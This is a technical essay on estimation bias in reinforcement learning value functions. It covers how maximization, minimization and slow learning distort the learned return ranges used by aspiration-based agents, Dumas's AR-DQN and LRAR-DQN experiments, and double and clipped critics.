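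E[ max Q̂(s, a) ] ≥ max E[ Q̂(s, a) ]

Learned minimum and maximum values go wrong because the same estimate is used both to choose the action and to value it. An error that makes an action look best therefore also enters the value of the state. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

### How large is the bias?

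Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a prime reason why reinforcement learning often failed when researchers combined it with neural networks and similar methods. If the errors of m actions are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, the training target is too high on average by up to

γε · (m − 1) / (m + 1)

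The bias reaches this size when all actions are equally good. Van Hasselt and colleagues give a short proof for ε = 1. The probability that one error is below x is (1 + x)/2, so the probability that all m errors are below x is ((1 + x)/2)^m. This is the distribution of the largest error, which averages (m − 1)/(m + 1). Before discounting, the bias is therefore 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

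The bias is largest in states where the choice of action hardly matters, and it shrinks as one action becomes clearly better than the rest. For two actions whose true values differ by g, with ε = 1, the average overestimation is (2 − g)³/24. It falls from 0.33 at g = 0 to 0.04 at g = 1, and is zero from g = 2 onward because the errors can no longer reverse the order of the actions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors. Suppose that

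- all m ≥ 2 actions in a state have the same true value V,
- the errors of the estimates add up to zero, and
- the average squared error is C > 0.

Then the highest estimate is at least

V + √( C / (m − 1) )

The proof is by contradiction. Let b = √(C/(m − 1)) and suppose that every error is below b. The errors add up to zero and are not all zero, so at most m − 1 of them are positive. Let n be the number of positive errors. These add up to less than nb, so the negative errors add up to less than nb in absolute value. The squares of the positive errors therefore sum to less than nb², and the squares of the negative errors to less than n²b². All the squares together then sum to less than n(n + 1)b², which is at most (m − 1)mb² = mC. This contradicts the fact that they sum to mC.

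With ten actions and C = 1, the bound is 1/3. It is reached when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and the tenth is too low by 3. The bound falls as the number of actions grows only because the errors can then be more lopsided. With typical errors, the overestimate grows with the number of actions, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*. They ran Q-learning on a bandit whose arms all had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, the highest estimate was above 0 for every number of arms they tried, and it was higher with 80 arms than with 20.

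The lower bound holds for errors from any source, so overestimation can occur without random rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated this with ten actions whose true values were equal in every state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to exact values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighboring states each time. The highest of the ten curves still lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the sampled points exactly but strayed further from the true value between them, and the overestimation grew. A larger network therefore does not necessarily reduce the overestimation.

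### The lower endpoint and the width of the range

The minimum of a set of numbers is the negative of the maximum of their negatives, so both results apply to the lower endpoint with the sign reversed. With uniform errors, the minimum is too low by up to ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. Under the conditions of the lower bound, the lowest estimate is at most V − √(C/(m − 1)). *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes this case for a learner that minimizes cost and underestimates future costs. The bias shrinks as more samples reduce the noise.

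The two biases together widen the range. If ten actions are equally good and their errors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the estimated range runs on average from 0.82 below the true value to 0.82 above it. Its average width is 1.64, although the true width is zero.

Suppose an agent is making the last decision of an episode, and all ten actions have a true return of 5. The agent's estimated interval is about 4.18 to 5.82, so it accepts a target of 5.6 and mixes two actions whose estimates average 5.6. It receives 5, which is 0.6 too low. With a target of 4.4, it overshoots by 0.6. The agent chooses among the actions to steer its return, but the choice has no effect.

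If the learned minimum and maximum come from the same set of estimates, the gap between them also has a lower bound that does not depend on the number of actions. Suppose all actions have the same true value, and the estimation errors add up to zero and have an average square of C. The estimates then span at least 2√C, because the variance of any set of numbers is at most a quarter of the square of its range. For example, with ten actions and C = 1, the highest estimate can be as little as 1/3 above the true value, but the lowest is then 3 below it.

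### How errors reach earlier states

Bootstrapping passes the bias on, because a state's value enters the training targets of the actions that lead to it. The learned maximum for these actions is therefore also too high, and the learned minimum too low. Taking the highest of the maximum estimates and the lowest of the minimum estimates then adds further bias.

Suppose an episode has ten decisions with ten actions each, every reward is 0, and each estimate inherits the bias of the next state and adds a new independent error drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The upper endpoint is then too high by an average of 0.82 at the last decision, 1.64 at the second-to-last, and 8.2 at the first. The lower endpoint is too low by the same amounts. At the start, the agent's range is about −8.2 to 8.2, so it would accept a target of 8 and receive 0. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, the bias at each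 end could grow to about 82.

If the errors come only from random rewards, more data reduces them, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound for Q-learning with a table instead of a network, in a small problem where one state leads to another with k equivalent actions. After n episodes, the overestimation in the earlier state is at least of the order of

σ · √( k log k ) / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It holds for every sufficiently exploratory way of choosing actions, with step sizes that shrink as one over the number of visits. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. A neural network has additional errors from generalizing between states, and these need not shrink in the same way.

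### Measured overestimation at the upper end

Van Hasselt and colleagues made the first large measurement of the effect, using DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network. They chose Atari games as a favorable case because the network was flexible and the games were deterministic. They trained the agent on each game for 200 million frames, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99. At regular intervals, they let it play for 125,000 steps and averaged its estimated values over the states it visited. After training, they ran the best policy it had found and averaged the discounted returns it received from each state. Without bias, the two averages should match at the end of training.

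DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so high that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's score fell as the estimates rose. In Pong, DQN overestimated slightly and still played optimally.

Even in Pong, an aspiration-based agent that took DQN's estimate as its maximum achievable return and aimed for that maximum would fall short by the full amount of the overestimation.

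The problem persists in recent systems, although most now contain some countermeasure. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, built 64 variants of a common algorithm that trains a policy together with critics, the networks that estimate its values. They tested the variants on 14 simulated robot tasks and compared the critics' estimates with returns from rollouts. Overestimation was the measured fault most strongly linked to poor returns, except in two tasks with a simulated dog, where it was highest but other faults predicted returns better. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that the best-known correction to DQN only partly removes the bias. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), performance dropped substantially without the step that discards the highest values from the training target.

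Corrections can also go too far. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) measured the bias of three algorithms on four simulated walking and running tasks. As one setting decreased, the bias moved from underestimation to overestimation, and the best setting depended on the task. In some tasks, an agent that overestimated earned higher returns. Tuning a maximizer for its score therefore won't necessarily produce unbiased values, and an aspiration-based agent that used those values would inherit any remaining bias.

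### Measured underestimation at the lower end

Few researchers train agents to find the lowest possible return, but safe reinforcement learning comes close. Its agents maximize a reward while keeping a separate total, called the cost, below a limit. The cost might count collisions or moments of speeding. A second critic estimates the future cost, and when the estimate exceeds the limit, training moves the policy toward actions with a lower estimated cost. This selects actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as a maximizer selects actions whose reward it overestimates. The size of the estimate also matters, as it does for an aspiration-based agent, because the learner compares it with a fixed limit.

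Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared a cost critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes and found that the critic severely underestimated the cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, repeated the comparison for two other methods, with 1,000 episodes per estimate. The critics of both methods consistently underestimated the cost across several environments.

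*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports the most recent figures, for agents that train on the predictions of a learned model of their world. In 17 of 18 runs, the model underestimated the cost the agents incurred over 14 steps. The exception was a run with almost no cost. In a combat game where the cost counted casualties, the gap was about a third of the actual cost. For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, it averaged 35 percent but ranged from 4 to 68 percent across the three runs.

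These figures are only indirect evidence about a learned lower endpoint. The model's forecasts of single-step cost were nearly right on average. In the combat game, at least part of the shortfall came from predicted next states that appeared to have lower cost than the real ones, which is a different error from taking a minimum over noisy estimates. In addition, a cost critic estimates the cost of a policy that also pursues reward. A critic for the lower endpoint would take the minimum at every update, so its minimization bias could well be larger.

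### Initial values near zero

A new network usually outputs values close to zero, and it takes time to move away from them. Gao and colleagues derive a formula for how the initial error fades. If the training targets are right and each update moves the estimate by a fraction α of the distance, the fraction of the error that remains after m updates is

(1 − α)^m

With α = 0.1, 35 percent of the initial error remains after 10 updates and 0.5 percent after 50, if the training targets are correct. In practice, the targets are also wrong at first, because they contain estimates of later states that start near zero too. Information about distant rewards spreads backwards one step at a time.

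If a task never ends and pays between 0.5 and 1 at each step, depending on the action, the true range of return with γ = 0.99 is 50 to 100. A learner might start with every estimate at zero and repeatedly replace all of them with their one-step backups. After 69 rounds, its estimated range is about 25 to 50, with both endpoints at half their true values. The residuals are then about 0.25 for the lower endpoint and 0.5 for the upper one. According to the miss formula, an agent with any target in the estimated range overshoots by between 25 and 50.

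DQN computes its training targets with a frozen copy of its network, and van Hasselt and colleagues updated that copy every 10,000 steps. At about one round per update, 69 rounds take about 690,000 steps. That is a small part of a 50-million-step training run but most of a one-million-step run.

Slow learning can add to the minimization and maximization biases or oppose them, depending on the sign of the returns. When returns are positive, slow learning makes both estimated endpoints too low. Taking the minimum over noisy estimates also lowers the lower endpoint, so the two errors add up there. Taking the maximum raises the upper endpoint, so the errors oppose each other there, and the estimate can start too low and end too high. When returns are negative, slow learning makes both endpoints too high. When the range extends on both sides of zero, slow learning makes it too narrow.

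Costs are never negative, so a cost critic that starts near zero begins too low even without any minimization. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) compared cost estimates with the costs in recorded trajectories. They used five navigation tasks in which a robot had to avoid hazards and rarely incurred costs. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost and the robots exceeded their cost limits. They attribute the bias to the rarity of the cost signals, an explanation that fits slow learning at least as well as it fits taking the minimum over noisy estimates.

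Critics can also learn too little difference between states. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) studied critics that estimate how likely a language model's unfinished answer is to turn out right. The researchers sampled several continuations from the same point, measured how many succeeded, and found that the critics gave overly similar values to different points within one answer. One reason is that training favors similar values by using the answer's final result as the target for every point in it. A learned minimum or maximum with this fault would be too low after a lucky turn and too high after an unlucky one. Rescaling relies on the difference between such states to adjust the agent's target.

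### States missing from the data

An agent with a middling target collects data by behaving moderately, but the upper endpoint of the range depends on what happens when the agent maximizes from the current step on, and the lower endpoint on what happens when it minimizes. Suppose there are two actions at each step and the maximizer always takes the first. A policy that chooses by fair coin toss matches the maximizer for ten steps in one episode out of 1,024, and for twenty steps in about one in a million.

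A learner that collects its data by always maximizing return visits neither the states a minimizer would reach nor the states in between, where the aspiration-based agent will spend much of its time. Good coverage requires episodes in which the learner acts moderately up to some point and then either maximizes or minimizes return.

The training loss does not reveal such gaps, as the two-state process described by Fujimoto and colleagues shows. Taking the maximum or minimum increases the error because it selects whichever poorly supported estimate is most extreme. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) reports that learning from data collected by a different policy can cause costs to be underestimated, and that bootstrapping can make this error large.

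An untried action can also affect the learned minimum and maximum differently. Suppose a state has two familiar actions worth 8 and 10, and a third worth 6 that the agent has never tried and still estimates at its initial value of 0. The learned maximum is correct at 10, but the learned minimum is 0 instead of 6. With a target of 4, the agent mixes the untried action equally with the one worth 8 to get an estimated average of 4, but it actually receives 7 on average.

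If the untried action were worth 12 instead, the upper endpoint would be too low, but the agent would only turn down targets between 10 and 12. An agent that keeps learning eventually corrects the lower endpoint by trying the action and observing its return. If it learns from a fixed dataset, the error remains.

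## What happened when neural networks learned the range?

In 2023, Clément Dumas trained neural networks to estimate the bounds that an aspiration-based agent needs. This is still the most direct test of the idea. His agents met their targets more reliably when they subtracted each reward from the target than when they rescaled the target, but he reported that the networks' values were too low. He concluded that his implementation was not yet stable enough to replace a maximizing agent. Heitzig supervised the work, a two-month internship and Dumas's first project in reinforcement learning. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, Dumas's project page, links to the report, a blog post and the code.

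### Three networks that depend on one another

Dumas's first algorithm, AR-DQN, adds aspiration rescaling to DQN. It trains three networks at once:

- Q̂(s, a) estimates the return after action a if the agent then goes on pursuing its target.
- Q̂+(s, a) estimates the return if the agent takes a, then the best-looking action in the next state, and then resumes its usual policy.
- Q̂−(s, a) estimates the same with the worst-looking action in the next state.

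After a transition with reward r to state s′, the three networks learn toward these values:

Q̂+: r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′)

Q̂−: r + γ · min Q̂(s′, a′)

Q̂: r + γ · [ (1 − λ′) · min Q̂(s′, a′) + λ′ · max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

Here λ′ is the relative position of the agent's target in the new state. The agent computes it as the position of Q̂ between Q̂− and Q̂+ for the action it just took. A setting, μ, can pull λ′ back toward its previous value, which is meant to keep the agent from swinging between near-maximizing and near-minimizing behavior.

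All three networks learn from Q̂, which estimates returns under a policy that depends on all three. A change in Q̂ changes both bounds, the next λ and the agent's behavior, so Q̂ must then estimate returns under a different policy. The learner also stores each λ with its transition and reuses it after the networks that produced it have changed. Dumas suspected that this mutual dependence made learning unstable.

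Another weakness is that the networks receive the state as input but not the current target. An agent can reach the same state with much or little still to collect and should behave differently in each case, but Q̂ gives the same estimate for both. Dumas therefore had to train a new agent for every target.

### The tasks and the error measure

Dumas used three small tasks and scaled the rewards so that the best policy in each has a return of 1. The first was an iterated bandit, in which the agent chooses among several arms for a fixed number of rounds. Each arm pays a fixed amount plus random noise, and the agent observes only the number of rounds played. In the second, a boat race on a small grid, a move earns 3 points if it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and costs 1 point otherwise. The third was an empty room in which the agent has to walk to a goal square. It receives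 nothing until it arrives, and then

1 − 0.9 · (steps taken) / (maximum steps)

If time runs out first, it receives 0.

Unless he states otherwise, each return in his plots is an average over 10 training runs, with 100 evaluation episodes per run. To compare settings of AR-DQN, he gave the algorithm ten different targets, trained it on each, and combined the ten misses into one number:

Err = √( Σ (achieved return − target)² / 10 )

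A perfect agent scores 0. If the ten targets were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, an agent that always maximized would score about 0.59, and one that always returned 0.5 would score about 0.32. The measure squares the misses, so it does not distinguish an overshoot from a shortfall. Dumas plots the results but gives no figures for them in the text.

### How low estimates trapped the agent

The first version of AR-DQN missed its targets even in the bandit. Dumas attributed this to low estimates early in training, which led the agent to treat reachable targets as out of reach. When it stopped trying random actions, it settled into a poor policy.

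A hypothetical example shows how such a policy can persist. A bandit has ten rounds and two arms that pay 0 and 0.1, so the true range is 0 to 1. The agent has been choosing by coin toss, and its estimates assume that it will average 0.05 in every later round. At the start, it therefore values the better arm at 0.1 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.55 and the other at 0.45. If the target is 0.8, the agent plays the better arm because its estimate is closer. That arm's Q̂ of 0.55 is halfway between Q̂− = 0.5 and Q̂+ = 0.6, so λ is ½, and the new target is the middle of the next state's estimated range, 0.45. The agent then tosses a coin in every remaining round and averages 0.55 in total.

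The agent's experience now agrees with its estimates, so more training does not change them. In the miss formula, every residual is zero, and the whole miss of −0.25 comes from clipping at the first step. The rescaled target lies inside the next state's estimated range, so the 0.25 that the agent estimated to be unreachable drops out of the calculation.

Dumas repaired this by carrying the missing part forward. The agent adds the difference between its target and the estimated value of the chosen action to the rescaled target:

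τ(t+1) = ( τ(t) − Q̂(s, a) ) / γ + rescaled target

In the example, the new target becomes 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.7, which is again above the estimated range, so the agent plays the better arm again. It does so for six rounds, until the remaining target of 0.2 lies inside the estimated range. It then collects 0.2 in the last four rounds and ends with exactly 0.8.

The repaired agent behaved much like this in training. According to *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the agent began each episode with the highest-reward actions whatever its target, because its estimates of future reward were still small, and it overshot the target. Later in training, it began to avoid rewards toward the end of each episode, and its average return fell.

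### Subtracting the reward instead

Dumas compared rescaling with the subtractive update, which he calls a hard update. With a discount factor, the rule is:

τ(t+1) = ( τ(t) − r(t) ) / γ

This rule keeps an exact account of what the agent has collected. Rearranged, it gives r(t) = τ(t) − γτ(t+1). When we add up the discounted rewards of an episode of T steps, all the intermediate targets cancel:

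return = τ(0) − γ^T · τ(T)

In every episode, the return equals the starting target minus the amount left over at the end, however bad the agent's value estimates are. The estimates affect the return only by changing this leftover. If the agent knows the rewards of its last decision, and the remaining target lies between the lowest and highest of them, the leftover averages zero and the agent meets its target on average. Earlier mistakes do harm only if they push the remaining target out of this range.

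Suppose an agent in the ten-round bandit always estimates its lowest and highest achievable returns at half their true values, and its target is 0.5. With rescaling, the target is at the top of the estimated range, so λ is 1 in every round. The agent plays the better arm ten times and collects 1, twice its target. With the subtractive update, each payment of 0.1 lowers the remaining target by 0.1, and the agent collects exactly 0.5.

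The subtractive update fails when luck makes the remaining target impossible to reach. In Dumas's example, an agent knows all the rewards exactly and has a target of 10. Its first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If it receives 15, its remaining target is −5, but no action in that state can remove the surplus, so the episode ends with 15. If it receives 1, it aims for the remaining 9 and gets it, for a total of 10. The average total is 12.5, which overshoots the target by 2.5 because half of the episodes end with a remaining target of −5.

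To average 10, the agent would have to collect only 5 in the second state, to offset the lucky one. But the subtractive update counts only the rewards of the current episode, so the agent's target there is still 9. Rescaling can lower that target because λ depends on the average over both states, but only if the values are accurate.

### Blending the two rules

Dumas then combined the two rules with a setting ρ, where ρ = 0 gives the subtractive update and ρ = 1 gives the repaired form of rescaling:

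τ(t+1) = [ τ(t) − (1 − ρ) · r(t) − ρ · Q̂(s, a) ] / γ + ρ · (rescaled target)

A short derivation shows what ρ does to the miss. Adding up the rewards as before gives

miss = −E[ γ^T · τ(T) ] + ρ · E Σ γ^t · [ (1 − λ) · δ− + λ · δ+ ]

The first term is the leftover from the subtractive update. The second term contains the same residuals as the miss formula for pure rescaling, multiplied by ρ. With ρ = 0.1, an agent on a given path takes on a tenth of the residual error it would with full rescaling, but its remaining target is more likely to become infeasible.

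Dumas found that a small ρ was crucial for a low error, while the effect of μ was harder to predict. He took this as a sign that aspiration rescaling needed more work.

Dumas's tasks make this a fairly clean test of estimation error. If an action always has the same outcome and the values are exact, the rescaled target is ( Q̂(s, a) − r ) / γ, and the blended rule gives the subtractive update for every ρ. The boat race and the empty room, as he describes them, contain no randomness. In the bandit, noise affects the payments but not what the agent can collect later, so the two rules give the same new target on average. With exact values, ρ should therefore have made almost no difference, so the advantage of a small ρ must come from errors in the learned values.

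For the same reason, rescaling could at best match subtraction on these tasks. Rescaling has an advantage when luck changes what the agent can still achieve, as in the 12.5 example, and that does not happen in any of the three tasks.

### Two bounds that the agent learns in advance

At the end of the internship, Dumas tried LRAR-DQN, a design that avoids the circular dependence. It first trains two agents that each keep a fixed relative position at every step, λ− for the lower and λ+ for the higher. Their values, Q− and Q+, are then the ends of the range. The agent needs no third network because it gets the value of an action by clipping the target to the interval from Q− to Q+.

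This design lets the two networks learn independently and lets a user change the target without retraining. The bounds are also the values of fixed policies, so the backup condition holds once the networks have learned those values exactly.

In the bandit and the boat race, both agents had settled on their final policies after 100,000 training steps but still underestimated their values. With the subtractive update, the combined agent performed as well at 100,000 steps as at 1 million, while with rescaling it performed worse at 100,000 steps and caught up only by 1 million. The two updates would be equivalent on these tasks if the values were exact, so the gap at 100,000 steps reflects the remaining error in the values.

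An agent with a fixed λ can learn the right policy long before its value estimates are accurate. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 and λ is 0.7. The agent aims for 7, so it plays the third action with probability 0.4 and the second otherwise. If it estimates the actions at 0, 2.5 and 5, it aims for 3.5 and still plays the third action with probability 0.4. Scaling all the estimates, or adding the same amount to each, leaves its behavior unchanged. These errors can change the behavior of the agent that combines the two bounds, because its user states the target in real units of return.

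The timing fits a network whose estimates rise slowly from initial values near zero. If DQN's frozen network is updated at the interval van Hasselt and colleagues used, it is updated only about ten times in 100,000 steps, so rewards much more than ten steps away would hardly have affected the estimates by then.

### The empty room

LRAR-DQN performed poorly in the empty room. Dumas suggested that the two agents had visited different states during training. The lower agent seemed to learn to stay in the top-left corner, while the upper agent learned to reach the goal in reasonable time. Rescaling compares Q− with Q+ in the same state, so in most places at least one of the two networks would give unreliable estimates. He proposed continuing to train both networks on the states that the combined agent visits, but he tested neither the explanation nor the remedy.

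The upper bound may have been poor for reasons unrelated to coverage. Ordinary DQN was already unstable in this room. When Dumas trained agents with a fixed λ, the return rose with λ but dropped at λ = 1, where the agent is a plain maximizer and should have done best. He also had no time to tune the settings for this task.

The reward scheme makes the task hard for subtraction as well. The agent receives nothing until the final step, so no earlier rewards can correct its course. To meet a target of 0.5, it has to arrive after about 56 percent of the allowed time, or mix early arrivals with failures. Its observation encodes the tiles of the room but apparently not the number of steps taken, which determines the reward. If so, the agent would struggle to time its arrival even with well-trained networks.

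### What the experiments leave open

The experiments support the claim that rescaling needs accurate values, at least when the errors are underestimates. Dumas reports underestimation throughout. Taking a maximum and a minimum over noisy estimates should widen the range, but Dumas never reports this.

His algorithms may have suppressed that widening. If the highest estimate in a state is too high by b and the lowest too low by b, a value at relative position λ between them is wrong by

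λb − (1 − λ)b = (2λ − 1)b

At λ = ½ the two errors cancel, and at λ = 0.8 only 0.6b remains. AR-DQN and LRAR-DQN both pass such intermediate values back to earlier states, so the bias accumulates more slowly than in a learner that takes the maximum at every step. Agents that learn the true extremes could show a different pattern of errors. The short tasks may also have helped keep the bias small.

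Dumas did not tabulate the errors of the bounds next to the misses they caused, so readers cannot check the miss formula against his runs. He used a standard software library's default network and spent much of the internship trying to stabilize the algorithms, often with little improvement. A better-tuned learner might need far fewer than 1 million steps.

Dima and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose to learn the values of their reference policies with methods such as expected SARSA, which estimates the value of a given policy by averaging over its next actions instead of taking the maximum. Its training target is

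r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q̂(s′, a′)

They base their optimism on the preliminary single-metric experiments, for which they report no task, error or comparison. The corrected version of February 2025 adds no data. Their proposed method resembles LRAR-DQN more than AR-DQN, because the policies behind the bounds stay fixed while the agent learns the values. Even if the method works, some of their safety criteria would also require the agent to learn the transition probabilities.

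The project switched from learning to planning. *SatisfIA*, a call for participants in the AI Safety Camp research program, still proposed to study mostly variants of reinforcement learning. Trouble with the learning algorithms was one reason for the switch, but *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* also mentions comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an interest in designs with provable safety. The switch is therefore only weak evidence that learning cannot work. The archived *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024) accompanies the planning algorithm for several metrics.

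Nobody appears to have published a replication of AR-DQN or LRAR-DQN, or a later implementation with measured errors in the bounds. The closest relative in deep reinforcement learning comes from Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their agent, DηN, keeps a running total called the stock, which it updates by

c(t+1) = ( c(t) + r(t+1) ) / γ

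If the stock starts at minus the target, it always equals minus the remaining target under the subtractive update. DηN receives the stock as an input, so its network can learn different values for the same state depending on how much is left to collect, which AR-DQN's network could not do. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could obtain various scores within a range, and the initial stock set the score it aimed for.

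This is encouraging evidence that subtraction can work with a neural network in a game much larger than Dumas's tasks. But DηN optimizes a function of the whole distribution of returns, such as how close the return comes to a target. It does not estimate lower and upper bounds, so the result does not show whether an agent can learn a range well enough to rescale a target.

Work on satisficing has continued, but with thresholds instead of exact targets. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), an agent plays a bandit and looks for an arm whose average reward exceeds a given level. The usual error measure for such agents grows only when a reward falls below the level, so an agent that overshot as AR-DQN did early in training would score perfectly.

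## Do double and clipped critics repair both ends of the range?

Double and clipped critics can repair both ends of the range, but only if modified. The standard versions were designed for maximizing agents, so they correct only the upper endpoint. Applying the most common version unchanged to the lower endpoint pushes it further down. A mirrored version corrects both ends but narrows the range, and the agent must then compute its endpoints while acting exactly as it did in training. Nobody appears to have tested this on an aspiration-based agent. The experiments below measured maximizers and, in two cases, agents with a cost limit, so the consequences for an agent with a target are inferred from the miss formula and short calculations.

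### One estimate selects, another evaluates

Hado van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), tackled maximization bias by using one estimate to select the action and another to value it. His learner keeps two estimates, A and B, and trains them on different transitions. When it updates A, it moves Q̂_A(s, a) toward

r + γ · Q̂_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q̂_A(s′, ·)

When it updates B, A and B switch roles. If a chance error in A makes an action look best, there is no reason to expect the same error in B. For the lower endpoint, a* is the action with the lowest estimate.

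Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning removes the upward bias but can create a downward one. If both sets of estimates, A and B, are right on average, the value that B gives to the action A selects averages to that action's true value, which can't exceed the true value of the best action. This average is therefore exact if A always selects one of the best actions, as when all actions are equally good, and too low otherwise. By symmetry, the lower endpoint comes out too high, so double Q-learning makes the range too narrow instead of too wide.

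Double estimation can underestimate the best action's value by more than ordinary Q-learning overestimates it. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in true value and each estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The estimator that selects the action picks the worse one one time in eight, so the double estimate is too low by 0.125 on average, while ordinary Q-learning is too high by 0.04. Double estimation helps most where many actions are about equally good.

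In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, the player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing for a return of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a common step-size rule valued every bet at more than $22, although the best achievable return is zero. Double Q-learning's estimates were much closer to the true values and were not significantly too low. An aspiration-based agent with Q-learning's estimates would accept a target of $20 and keep losing money.

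### Results on 57 Atari games

Double DQN brings the idea to deep networks at almost no extra cost. DQN already keeps a frozen copy of its network, so van Hasselt and colleagues let the current network, with weights θ, select the action and let the copy, with older weights θ⁻, evaluate it:

r + γ · Q̂(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q̂(s′, · ; θ)

Its estimates ended much closer to the returns the agent actually received than DQN's did, and its scores were higher.

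But the copy is only a slightly older version of the same network, so the two share many of their errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado measured the effect in *Deep Double Q-learning* by training agents on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, and comparing estimated values with actual returns, much as van Hasselt and colleagues had done. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward.

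Their own algorithm trains two value functions, each on its own batches of data and each with the other as its evaluator. The two share all layers of a network except the last. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised the score in 47, and an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results rose by 31 percent. Two further versions share fewer layers or none:

| Version | Estimation bias | Gain in average score over Double DQN |
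|---|---|---|
| Only the last layer separate | Usually too high, but less than Double DQN | 31% |
| Last two layers separate | Lower, often below zero | 32% |
| Fully separate networks | Lowest, often below zero | 23% |

The version with fully separate networks had the lowest estimates and the smallest gain. When Nagarajan, White and Machado also gave each value function its own store of past experience, the estimates fell further, and the scores of the fully separate networks dropped substantially. They conclude that less overestimation doesn't necessarily improve performance, because the changes that separate the two functions also make them harder to train.

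A designer who needs an accurate upper endpoint might rank these versions differently from one who wants high scores, but the measurements give only limited guidance. They average over all the states an agent visits, so overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others. The agents also visited only states that a near-maximizer reaches, and none learned a minimum return.

### Taking the smaller of two critics

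Double DQN works poorly when an agent has a separate network, the actor, that chooses actions from a continuous range. The actor changes slowly, so the current and the older estimates of its behavior are almost identical. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found little improvement from it on two simulated robots, and a full double Q-learning version still overestimated. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics toward one shared target, which uses the smaller of their values for the actor's next action:

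r + γ · min{ Q̂₁(s′, a*), Q̂₂(s′, a*) }

This rule, clipped double Q-learning, greatly reduced the overestimation and is now the usual choice for continuous actions.

The rule also lowers estimates that need no correction. When one action is clearly best, both critics agree on it and ordinary Q-learning has no bias, but the smaller of two values with independent uniform errors between −1 and 1 is too low by 1/3 on average. When ten actions are equally good, the first critic overestimates the selected action, so the smaller value is too low by only 0.02 on average. Jiang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks*, point out that clipping can only increase double Q-learning's existing underestimation, since the smaller of two values never exceeds either of them. Real critics learn from the same data and targets, so their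 errors are correlated and the effect is smaller than in this calculation.

It is better for a maximizer to underestimate values than to overestimate them. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger call underestimation "far preferable" because the actor avoids actions whose value looks low, so the error doesn't spread through the policy. But the actor favors overestimated actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the preference for underestimation as the standard view, and adds that underestimation may slow improvement.

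The argument relies on the agent avoiding actions with low estimates, which an aspiration-based agent does not do. Suppose an action on the last step truly yields 6 but the agent estimates 4. If its target is 4, it takes the action every time and overshoots by 2. Repeating the action has the advantage of giving the agent more data about it, but more data cannot remove an error in the training target, and clipping introduces one at every step.

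An upper endpoint that is too low can nevertheless be harmless for an agent with a target, because the estimated range may lie inside the true range, which is impossible if the upper endpoint exceeds the true maximum. So it is still better to underestimate the upper endpoint, although for a different reason, and to overestimate the lower one.

### The mirrored rule

For the lower endpoint, a second pair of critics must therefore use the larger of their two values, evaluated at the action that looks worst:

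upper: r + γ · min{ Q̂₁+(s′, a*), Q̂₂+(s′, a*) }, where a* has the highest Q̂₁+(s′, ·)

lower: r + γ · max{ Q̂₁−(s′, b*), Q̂₂−(s′, b*) }, where b* has the lowest Q̂₁−(s′, ·)

An easy mistake when estimating the lower end of the range is to copy a standard clipped critic and select the lowest-valued action instead of the highest, but still take the minimum over critics. Selecting the lowest-valued action already favors actions with downward errors, and taking the smaller critic lowers the estimate further.

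The never-ending task with rewards of 0.5 or 1 per step shows how these errors accumulate. Suppose it has one action for each reward, γ = 0.99, and every estimate carries a fresh, independent error between −1 and 1. Solving for the values at which each method settles gives:

| Learning rule | Lower endpoint | Upper endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 50 | 100 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 36 | 114 |
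| Double Q-learning | 64 | 86 |
| Smaller critic at both ends | 17 | 67 |
| Smaller critic above, larger below | 83 | 67 |

Using the smaller of the two critics' estimates at both ends shifts the whole range down, so the agent accepts a target of 25 that even the worst policy would exceed. It may also miss a feasible target of 60 by choosing the higher-reward action until the remaining target falls below 50, after which it can only overshoot.

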